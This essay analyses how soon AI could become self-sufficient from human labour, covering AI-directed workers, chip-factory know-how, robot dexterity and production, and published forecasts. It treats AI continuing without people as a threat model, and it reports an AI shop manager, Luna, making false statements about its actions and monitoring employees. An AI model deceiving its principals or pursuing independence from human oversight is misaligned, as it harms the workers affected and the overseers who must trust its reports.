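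*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) later tested Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model that Anthropic has since surpassed, on the programming tasks. Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes to complete four tasks that had taken the teams 361 and 181 minutes. A researcher only had to plug in a laptop, enter the first prompt and approve Claude's commands. More human help would have slowed the AI down on those tasks.

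The model still failed to get the robot to bring back the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough, whereas the original teams had managed this with handheld controllers after some practice. One researcher with more robotics experience also successfully programmed the robot to do it. The experiment involved only two teams and one day of human work, but it suggests that a person's main contribution can shift quite quickly from solving the problem to providing manual work and physical judgement.

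An AI agent called Luna manages a shop with human staff in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, and that another AI agent recruited a barista for the company's café.

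Luna made mistakes that a competent manager would usually avoid, including scheduling problems and large, unnecessary orders. According to an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also made false statements about its actions, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. These problems occurred in spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

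San Francisco's AI-run shop tests management more than AI-directed labour. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes staff greeting customers and restocking shelves, which most people can do without AI guidance. Novices and experts would get similar scores on these tasks, leaving hardly any gap for AI guidance to close. An AI-run bicycle repair shop with no experienced mechanics would be a more informative experiment.

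AI agents can also hire people for single tasks through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. More than 518,000 people had signed up by the middle of that month, according to a WIRED figure quoted in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. But signing up is easy, and Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in that time. The company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator mentions live trials such as an AI-managed laundromat. RentAHuman is decent evidence that AI agents could easily find people for simple jobs, but it doesn't measure whether they can direct people through difficult ones.

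### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Better direction could also reduce the number of workers AI needs by making each one more productive. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 research note from the organisation Forethought, estimates that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which the note rounds down to about 10 and describes as uncertain.

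The last doubling comes from adding people, so output per worker would rise only sixfold even if all three factors were right. Sixfold is the relevant figure for AI's dependence on human labour. If six million people sustained an AI population, one million could do so after such a gain, provided the work didn't require people in more than a million places at once.

Forethought bases the first factor partly on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. The top is twice the bottom but only a third higher than the midpoint of $19.50. Pay also varies with local prices, danger and how hard it is to find workers, none of which an AI can change by giving instructions.

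Its other evidence, from studies of people within the same firm, is better. The best workers in those studies produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. People in the same firm share machines and managers, so more of the difference must come from the workers themselves. Some of it is knowledge, which an AI could pass on, but some is strength, stamina or dexterity. But AI might raise workers above today's best, as Forethought argues. The experienced ultrasound users did improve with AI, although that study measured image quality, not output.

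The second factor relies on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Good management accounts for part of this gap, and AI could help with planning, maintenance and scheduling. But a top firm may also have newer machines, a better location or a brand that lets it charge more. It may have better workers too, in which case multiplying the gap between firms by the gap between workers partly double-counts their advantage. AI would also have to manage well to make a firm more productive, and Luna made scheduling errors.

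Doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if they have enough equipment. A factory that closes at night could add a second shift, but chip factories already run around the clock. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for two-thirds of production costs, doubling the workers without adding machines raises output by about 59%.

| Source of extra output | Forethought's estimate | A more cautious illustration |
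|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | 1.5× |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | 2× |
| More manual workers | 2× | 1.6× |
| Total output | About 10× | About 5× |
| Output per worker | 6× | About 2.4× |

The first two cautious figures are guesses based on the assumption that AI direction could remove only half of each gap. They show that a fivefold gain is about as easy to defend as a tenfold one. Pay and productivity gaps mostly measure how much workers and firms differ, and instructions could remove only some of those differences. A factory could find out how much by giving AI direction to randomly chosen shifts and comparing their output over several months with that of other shifts using the same machines. As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have done this.

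### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

The main objection to AI-directed labour is that an AI can't pass on know-how it doesn't have. Chip factories are a hard case because so much of their know-how is tacit. In his debate with Cotra, Lee pointed out that repairs there require someone with very specific knowledge who will work the night shift, and that such people are hard to find in America. He thought the difficulty of transferring this knowledge from Taiwan might be the main obstacle to making more chips in the United States.

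*The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the blogger dnhkng, makes the same argument by comparing TSMC with its Korean rival Samsung. The two companies use the same ASML machines, but the essay puts TSMC's yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work) above 90% for 3-nanometre chips and Samsung's at around 50%. It attributes the difference to decades of unwritten experience, and adds that Samsung has been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019.

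These figures need better sources than a personal blog, because chipmakers treat their yields as trade secrets and most published numbers are leaks or estimates. Part of the difference between Samsung and TSMC may also come from transistor design, since Samsung adopted a new type of transistor for its 3-nanometre chips while TSMC kept the older one.

Even if the figures are right, they matter less for AI's survival than for competition between companies. A factory whose yield fell from 90% to 50% would still make 56% of its usual number of working chips. In the hypothetical chip industry with 3,000 people left, a third of normal output was enough to maintain the AI population. But Samsung's engineers have a great deal of tacit knowledge too. A factory full of newcomers might produce no working chips at all, and we can't estimate that factory's yield by comparing two expert companies.

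An AI could handle much of what dnhkng calls tacit knowledge quite well. In one example, a machine runs slightly too hot, so the morning shift adjusts a setting to compensate. In another, an experienced engineer recognises the cause of a pattern of defects by looking at it. An AI could learn the first from temperature records and the second from labelled images, then tell a newcomer what to change. Explaining how to seat a delicate part without scratching it is much harder, because the worker's hands have to learn the movement. The objection is therefore stronger for manual skill than for diagnosis.

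Manual skill can be taught too, but it takes time. According to the essay, TSMC gives American engineers for its Arizona factory 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan. If AI guidance cut that to a month, the threshold for unskilled workers would be within reach. If it cut the training only to nine months, AI would still depend on trained workers and need the experts' cooperation while those workers learned.

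Cotra first replied that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Lee wondered how large the profit would be. Automation would save several thousand salaries, but he doubted that a factory would run dramatically faster without its people. Cotra answered that companies would gain more from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable. The shortage of trained people he had described is also a reason to capture what they know.

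The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier, the moderator, pointed out that many of the components behind a chip offer no obvious payoff to a company that wants to train AI. For a supplier with five specialists, recording and training on their work might cost more than it would save in wages. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these jobs, much as chatbots learned many kinds of writing at once from broad training. APEX shows how training on experts' work might begin, but recordings cover common procedures much better than rare faults, because a fault that occurs once in five years provides very few examples for an AI to learn from.

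APEX provides some early evidence for Cotra's second reply, that a more capable AI could learn by trial and error. When researchers used it to find the right settings for a coating, they needed 2 measurements instead of the 12 they would otherwise have made. It also proposed a different method when a soft layer was too difficult to transfer to a wafer. But these were small problems, and the researchers who carried out the work were skilled enough to catch bad suggestions.

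Samsung's experience, if the essay describes it correctly, suggests that trial and error can be slow even for thousands of experienced engineers with a large budget. An AI might learn more from each attempt, but it couldn't speed up the factory's processes. If a wafer took three months to complete, an AI that waited for finished chips could test only four successive rounds of changes a year. It could learn faster by testing many settings in parallel and measuring wafers partway through. Trial and error is riskier for repairs, because a failed attempt can destroy the machine.

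ASML's support service would be a good place to test both replies, because the engineer who reads a machine's data is already separate from the people who work on the machine. An AI could first replace the remote engineer while the usual staff did the repair. In a second trial, mechanics who had never seen the machine could do the physical work under the AI's direction, using a training machine that could be damaged without serious consequences. If the AI succeeded with the usual staff but failed with the mechanics, the missing knowledge would mainly be hands-on skill. Both trials should include some faults that no expert had demonstrated to the AI, to test how well it could solve unfamiliar problems.

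## Measuring how far robots can replace manual workers

An AI that could direct newcomers through any repair would still need their hands. Robots could take over that work, but a count of robots reveals little about how much of it they could do, because a robot may be slow, often broken or unable to do the job. A better measure is the amount of human work that a fleet does in a year:

human-equivalent hours = working robots × hours each runs per year × speed compared with a person

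A robot that runs 6,000 hours a year at half human speed does 3,000 hours of human work, as much as one and a half full-time employees. This calculation applies only to jobs the robot has the skill to do. If robots can't connect a cable, for example, adding more of them won't get any cabling done. Poor reliability reduces the hours a robot works, and repairs require labour. The number of robots in use depends on how fast factories can make them and how long each one lasts.

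### Brains or bodies

Neither Cotra nor Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are good enough to replace people. In their debate, Cotra attributed this mainly to poor control software, which she thinks was also the main problem for self-driving cars, while Lee put more weight on the robots' physical limitations. The cause affects any forecast, because if robots lack only good software, an update could make every existing robot useful, but if their bodies are inadequate, somebody has to design better ones and build them by the million.

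Lee says that robot hands are far less sensitive and precise than human hands, and that robots break too often. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out motor would not be worth buying, however good its software. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

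Lee's main example was Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he watched them carry lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs and thin profit margins held them back. This is a fair warning that a working robot may not be profitable, but lunch delivery is a small market. A robot that could do most manual jobs would attract far more investment.

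Part of Lee's case about hands comes from *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

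Companies such as Tesla and Figure train humanoids largely on videos of people at work, which don't record what those people feel through touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this leaves out essential data. Speech recognition succeeded partly because telephone engineers had already learned which parts of a sound people need to understand it, and nobody has done the equivalent for touch. Brooks also says that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but his claims are specific enough to check.

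The match experiment also partly supports the other side. The woman lit the match even though she could feel forces only in the rest of her hand and arm. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still be useful to an AI population with no deadlines, because it could work through the night.

Binder argues that robots lack adequate control, not adequate hardware. If a person can do a job through a crude device, the device's hardware is good enough for that job. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

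This suggests a simple test in which a skilled person operates a robot remotely, and then an AI tries the same job with the same robot. If the person succeeds and the AI fails, the problem is the AI, not the robot's hardware. If the person fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the remote controls might be at fault. Brooks quotes a colleague's complaint that operators get no useful sense of touch and can do little more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. The test also lasts only as long as the job, so it can't settle Lee's complaint about durability.

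### Robot skill in late 2026

In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in simulation. They divided ten household and industrial tasks into 30 stages, such as opening a drawer, picking up a charger and inserting its plug. People wearing virtual-reality headsets and sensor gloves controlled the simulated robot hands and recorded 100 successful demonstrations of each stage. The researchers then trained six control methods on the recordings and gave each method 50 attempts at each stage.

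| Stage | Best of six methods, familiar scene | Best of six methods, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Turn a nut | 100% | 87% |
| Unscrew a cap | 62% | 33% |
| Type on a keyboard | 32% | 17% |
| Seat a nut on a bolt | 34% | 3% |
| Insert a plug | 16% | 2% |
| Average of all 30 stages, best single method | 61% | 49% |

The new scenes changed only what the robot saw, not the objects or physics, so a person would hardly have noticed the difference. Success on whole tasks was low because a robot has to complete every stage in order. The method that was best at inserting the plug opened the drawer 98% of the time, picked up the charger 92% of the time and inserted the plug 16% of the time. If those chances were independent, it would complete the whole task about 14% of the time.

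People completed all 30 stages with the same simulated hands, so in this benchmark the robots' control software is clearly the weak part. The benchmark makes the hardware look better than a real test would, since simulated fingers never wear out and Ping and colleagues warn that their simulator doesn't fully reproduce real contact. It also understates what current software can do, because the two general-purpose robot models among the six methods date from 2025.

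Newer software does better on the same hardware. *Beyond Actions* (2026) tested a new method on another set of simulated tasks for robot hands and reported a success rate of 51%, compared with 39% for one of the models in DexArena. On two-handed tasks, the rate rose from 10% to 37%. The new method was no better on one-handed tasks, and it succeeded at a two-handed assembly task only 9% of the time.

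ROBOTERA (2026), a press release from a maker of robot hands, describes tests in November 2026 of Nvidia's new GR00T 2 model on a robot with two of the company's five-fingered hands. The robot struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water in 75% of attempts, made banana yogurt in 60% and scooped granola in 80%. People had demonstrated the tasks while wearing a device that recorded the force at their fingertips as well as their movements, which begins to fill the gap in data that Brooks described. The press release doesn't give the number of attempts, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The result still weakens Brooks's argument, because he had used lighting a match to show how far robots had to go.

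Robots do much better at simple jobs. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a real one-armed robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at short tasks such as pressing a button or taking a toy carrot out of a pot. Xiaomi's humanoid in a car factory reached 98% on some tasks after four months of adjustments, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

Even a 98% success rate is low for a robot that works alone. At that rate, a robot that performed a task once a minute for 6,000 hours a year would fail 7,200 times. Many failures would be harmless, and the robot might correct some itself, but others would jam the line until someone cleared it. Lee pointed out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that people then found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The number of times per 1,000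 hours that a robot needs a person's help is therefore a better measure of self-sufficiency than its success rate.

Together, the results favour Cotra's view of skill, because control software has improved a good deal in a year and people can already do more with robot hands than AI can. The results do much less to answer Lee's point about durability, because none of the tests ran a fleet of robots for years and counted the repairs.

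The manufacturer Tianji Intelligence (2026) presented a prototype robot hand with 21 joints, specified to last one million empty grasps. A robot that closed each hand once every ten seconds would reach that limit in about 2,800 hours, or less than six months if it worked 6,000 hours a year. Gripping heavy objects would probably wear the hands out sooner. The hand might outlast its specification, but this is a short life for a part that would have to replace human hands.

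### Robots in data centres

Meta has been testing robots on work that keeps AI running. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. At Altoona, Iowa, a pair of two-armed robots made by Watney Robotics have practised swapping network cables since June 2025. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on again. At its Prometheus data centre in Ohio, ABB machines reseat components by taking them out and pushing them firmly back into place.

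More than a year into the trial, the Watney robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the most important machines for AI. Older robots that track inventory struggle with corners and loose cables, and their greyscale cameras can't distinguish a green warning light from a red one. Workers have to carry some of them between buildings. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

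These are weaknesses of particular machines, and some are easy to fix. A colour camera would solve the problem with the lights. Cabling is harder, because technicians have to reach between closely packed parts without disturbing them. It also resembles the plug task that most of the methods in DexArena failed.

Robots already do data-centre jobs that are easier than repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that robot dogs patrol large American data centres. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes two demonstrations at a trade fair in Shanghai in September. AgiBot's robot inserted the small optical modules that connect data-centre equipment, and an arm from Flexiv plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. A Shanghai factory already uses Flexiv's system to install memory cards. This factory work is easier than a repair because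 every server arrives in the same position and needs the same part.

One Meta worker said that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The number of people needed on site would fall by less, because keeping one person there at all hours takes about five staff. In a data centre with 20 technicians, the remaining 20% of the work would occupy only four. Julie Toth, an economist quoted by Information Age, expects that some human supervision will always be necessary because of dangers such as the diesel stored for backup generators. That is a good reason for an owner to keep people on site, but it doesn't show that machines could never manage the danger.

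### The last 1% of a job

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines rather than humanoids. A robot fixed to the floor is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than one that walks, and a person can carry the parts to it. Ten specialised machines at a solar site in Louisiana drive steel beams into the ground but can't wire a solar panel. According to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, they weigh 72 tons each and together drive almost 1,000 beams a day for a project that will help power Meta's Hyperion data centre.

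Output per worker could then rise enormously while people remained essential, as in the hypothetical chip industry with 3,000 people left. Lee therefore treats humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If employers can put humanoids into a growing share of jobs without changing anything else, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. Cotra would count automation of the AI production stack by any kind of machine, though she agreed that automating the last part might require humanoids or something more exotic.

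Lee also described an exception to his argument, in which cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder makes a similar point about tools, which engineers could mount directly on a robot's arm so that it never has to grip them. Redesign would help most in new factories, because in old ones it would mean replacing equipment that already works well for people.

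### How many robots factories could make

The best public study of robot production is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which Epoch AI published in April. It estimates how many robots of five kinds were made worldwide in 2025 and how long yearly production was taking to double.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
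| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the figure for humanoids because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because customers use those for inspection and security.

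Humanoid production has kept up the pace so far in 2026. The research firm International Data estimates, according to City News Service, that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, 432% more than a year earlier. If production had continued to double every six months from Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, the figure would have been about 21,000. The two estimates may not cover the same machines, so the small difference means little. The shipments were worth $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot, which is roughly a fifth less per robot than a year before. But robots that have been shipped aren't necessarily working, and Shanghai's official plan is to have only 8,000 humanoids on its production lines by 2028.

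The supply of parts would eventually limit this growth. Most parts are plentiful; the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about 3 million of one type, planetary reducers, each year. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six, so this supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any. The supply of a second type sets the same limit. This limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, or five doublings. At the present pace, production would reach it around 2028 if suppliers didn't expand.

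The limit assumes a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised joints per hand, and if most of the industry copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. There is therefore a trade-off between the dexterity of robots and the number that can be made. Denain and Rivière don't think this would slow early growth, because warehouse work rarely requires dexterous hands. It could matter more for self-sufficiency, which also requires delicate work.

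To estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, Denain and Rivière used past emergencies as reference classes, which are groups of similar past events that a forecaster starts from. The table shows the factor by which yearly production grew before and after each shock. The last column divides the "after" figure by the "before" figure.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
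|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. They expect humanoid production to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and to be doubling every nine months, which multiplies it by about 2.5 a year. If demand surged then and multiplied that annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 for three years, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. With the drones' 1.2, it would reach only about 5 million.

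They trust a second estimate more because it allows for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, which means much of 2028 would pass before production rose sharply. By this estimate, they judge 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

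Making 10 million robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The operating staff would work only 8 to 24 hours per robot, but this excludes the work of everyone who makes the parts and materials.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They deliberately leave out robots that help build more robots, and they don't consider what a superintelligent AI in charge might achieve. Either could make production grow faster after the first few waves. They also assume that robots can already do most manual work, so their figures for 2030 are not a forecast of when that will happen.

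### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* covers what Denain and Rivière left out. It examines how long a population of robots would take to double if robots did all the work of making more robots, AI could control them at least as well as people can, and physical technology were no better than today's. Here "robot doubling time" means the time the number of working robots and other productive machines takes to double. According to the paper, the last doubling in the world's robots took six years.

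Its first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. A billion-dollar factory that makes a billion dollars' worth of equipment a year could, in effect, copy itself in a year. The research note says that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. It must mean trillions, since the Abilene data centre alone cost about $31 billion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because 5.4 ÷ 2.6 is about 2.1 years with either unit. (The note's summary table also prints both of its formulas for doubling time upside down, although the calculations themselves are the right way up.)

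That ratio is the time factories would need to make an equal amount of equipment if the new equipment stood idle. If every new machine started work immediately, the doubling time would be about 17 months, or about 21 months if 8% of the equipment wore out each year. Forethought then argues that superhuman management could shorten the time by a factor of two to four, and estimates a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

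The weak point is that manufacturing doesn't produce just what it needs to expand. Much of its output is food, medicine and other goods that robots don't need, and it buys ore, electricity and transport from industries that would also have to double. Binder's calculation is better evidence because it includes those industries. He also gets a doubling time of about a year, and still less than two years once he allows for construction delays. But his figures are for an economy that is already fully automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time.

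Forethought's second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average person, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which the manufacturer spreads over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every two years, manufacturers would have to recover the cost of new factories in two years instead of ten, so the factory's share of the price would be five times as large. Even if the factory accounted for the whole price, the robot would cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, so it would almost break even. Forethought uses this reasoning to estimate a doubling time of one to two years, then halves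 it because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

A robot's earnings may cover the price of a second robot even if robots can't make one. The calculation works for a single buyer because other people's mines and factories supply the parts. If every robot's owner tried to buy another at once, reducers would run out long before the money did. Forethought rightly gives this estimate less weight than the first.

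The note gives two estimates of how long the number of robots might first take to double, on the order of a year in the main text and a few years at the end of the appendix. The longer estimate is safer for the early stages, when factories and power stations would still be under construction. Later doublings could be faster. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. For example, if the growth rate doubled after three doublings of two years each, the next doubling would take one year.

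### Replacing ten million workers

Suppose AI needs ten million manual workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 20 billion hours in total. A robot that runs 6,000 hours a year at half human speed supplies 3,000 human-equivalent hours, so replacing the workers would take about 6.7 million robots. If each robot lasts two years, factories would have to make about 3.3 million a year to keep the fleet at that size.

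| Speed compared with a person | Robots needed | Replaced each year if robots last 2 years | Replaced each year if robots last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3 million | 6.7 million | 1.3 million |
| 50% | 6.7 million | 3.3 million | 0.7 million |
| 100% | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 0.3 million |

The inputs are all illustrative, but the table shows that making robots last longer can help more than making them faster. Doubling a robot's speed halves the number of replacement robots needed each year, while extending its life from two years to ten cuts that number by four-fifths. If robots work at half speed and last two years, making 3 million a year would not quite maintain the fleet, and that is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. At the present limit of 500,000 a year, a fleet of these robots could never exceed 1 million,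 enough to replace 1.5 million workers. If they lasted ten years, the fleet could reach 5 million and replace 7.5 million workers.

These figures assume that somebody else repairs the robots. Without people, the fleet has to do its own repairs and make its own replacements, and only the remaining time is available for running power stations and chip factories:

hours left per robot = hours supplied − hours of repair − (hours to build a robot ÷ years it lasts)

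Suppose each robot supplies 3,000 human-equivalent hours a year, lasts two years, and takes 1,000 hours to build, including its parts and materials. Building it then takes 500 hours per year of its life. If it breaks down once a month and each repair takes ten hours, repairs use another 120 hours a year, leaving 2,380. Replacing the ten million workers would then take about 8.4 million robots.

The result is much worse for Lee's robot that breaks down every week. If each repair takes 40 hours, including the work of making and delivering the spare part, repairs use 2,080 hours a year. That leaves only 420 hours, and the fleet would need nearly 48 million robots. If each repair takes 60 hours, each robot needs 3,120 hours of repair a year but supplies only 3,000 hours of work, so building more robots doesn't help. Even if the robots did nothing except maintain the fleet, it would shrink as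 broken robots waited for repairs.

This weakness can stay hidden as long as people do the repairs. For example, robots might work at half human speed on most jobs but at only an eighth of human speed on repairs, which require delicate work in awkward places. With human mechanics, the robot that needs 2,080 hours of repair a year still does the equivalent of 3,000 hours of human work, so it may be worth owning. Without them, other robots would need 16,640 hours a year to do the same repairs, nearly three times as long as a robot runs. Such a fleet could be profitable for years and still break down soon after the mechanics left.

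The useful measurements are how many hours of repair a robot needs for every 1,000 hours it works, and how much of that repair other robots can do. Meta could record both in its trials. Makers of humanoid robots don't seem to publish either figure, although their customers presumably soon learn the first.

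## Turning the measurements into a dated forecast

Turning counts of workers and robots into a date requires estimating how fast they will change and how they combine. Cotra and Lee are among the few who have published dates for self-sufficient AI. Other forecasters have published dates for events that would probably come first. As of December 2026, no expert panel or forecasting site seems to have published a date for self-sufficiency.

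### The published dates

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. To make the second claim concrete, she said that if a plague killed everyone in the first quarter of 2036, AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. She repeated the ten-year estimate in June.

Lee's forecast in his debate with Cotra was much later, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median 50 years away. He expected people directed by AI to be able to do the physical work at least a decade before robots could, which would be by 2066 if robots arrived at his median date.

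In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also forecast the six milestones for AI research and production. She expected research adequacy within a couple of years, research parity perhaps a couple of years later, research supremacy within one more year, and then the three production milestones.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives two of Cotra's medians, early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034. His second milestone is more demanding than hers because it also covers everything needed to win a war, though he allows AIs a brief period to repurpose robots and factories.

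| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI research parity | Cotra | Median early 2030 |
| AI research parity | Greenblatt | Median early 2031 |
| AI production parity | Cotra | Median mid-2032 |
| AI production and military parity | Greenblatt | Median late 2034 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| AI-directed people could do the physical work | Lee | A decade or more before robots could |
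| Self-sufficient AI | Lee | Under 10% by 2046, 50% by 2076, 10–20% never |

Cotra's dates are compatible with one another because self-sufficiency might come some years after production reaches parity. At parity, automated factories could still be making too few chips to replace the ones that fail.

### Chaining the steps

Cotra's forecast rests on a chain of three steps. AI research becomes automated, the resulting AIs learn physical skills, and companies install them throughout the AI production stack. The chance that all three happen by a given date is

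P(all three) = P(research) × P(skills, given research) × P(roll-out, given both)

For the result to exceed 50%, the three probabilities have to average about 80%. For it to stay below 10%, as Lee's does over 20 years, they have to average less than about 46%. Lee doubts the physical steps more than the cognitive one, though. During the debate, Cotra recalled a post in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but lacked enough bodies. If he gave AI a 60% chance of having those abilities within 20 years (an illustrative figure), he would have to give the physical steps a combined probability of less than 17%. News about automated research should therefore change his forecast much less than news about robots.

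Forecasters can easily overlook the word "given" in the formula and multiply the steps' overall probabilities instead. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of three steps has a 90% chance of happening on time if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance that all three happen on time. The correct probability is 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. The steps are correlated because the same things, such as better learning algorithms or more investment, would speed up all of them. A forecaster who ignores this correlation will be too confident that self-sufficiency is far away.

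Adding up dates can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose each of three steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so adding the medians gives three years. But if the steps are independent, at least one will probably be slow, and the median total is 12 years. If a common cause makes them all fast or all slow, the median total is three years.

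Subtracting one median from another is an equally misleading way to estimate the time between two events. If AI research parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt expects AI to beat top human experts at nearly all remote work about 1.75 years later, but his medians for the two events are about 3.5 years apart. Cotra's medians for research and production parity are roughly two and a half years apart, which probably also overstates how long she would expect production parity to take once research parity had happened.

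A forecaster can also leave out a step, which usually makes the forecast too early. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, corrected such an omission in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Its model of AI progress had let AI systems benefit from new algorithms without allowing time to retrain them. Including that time made very fast progress less likely. On the other hand, steps can overlap, and Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time.

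Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long roll-out would take. Cotra thinks it would take a couple of years at most, partly because the AI industry sells few tightly regulated consumer products and its managers like new technology. AI companies could also take over suppliers that automate too slowly, and newer AI systems would be replacing earlier ones already in use. These arguments are convincing for chip design and data centres, but weaker for power grids and mines, which governments regulate heavily and which mostly serve customers outside the AI industry.

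### Extrapolating the supporting workforce

A second method skips the steps and follows the number of people AI needs. If that number falls by half at regular intervals, then

halvings needed = log₂(people needed now ÷ target)

Going from 30 million people to 1,000 takes about 15 halvings. The calculation is hypothetical because there is no series of measurements from which to estimate a rate.

| Assumed rate | Years to reach 1,000 people | Date, starting from the end of 2026 |
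|---|---|---|
| Two halvings a year | 7.5 | Mid-2034 |
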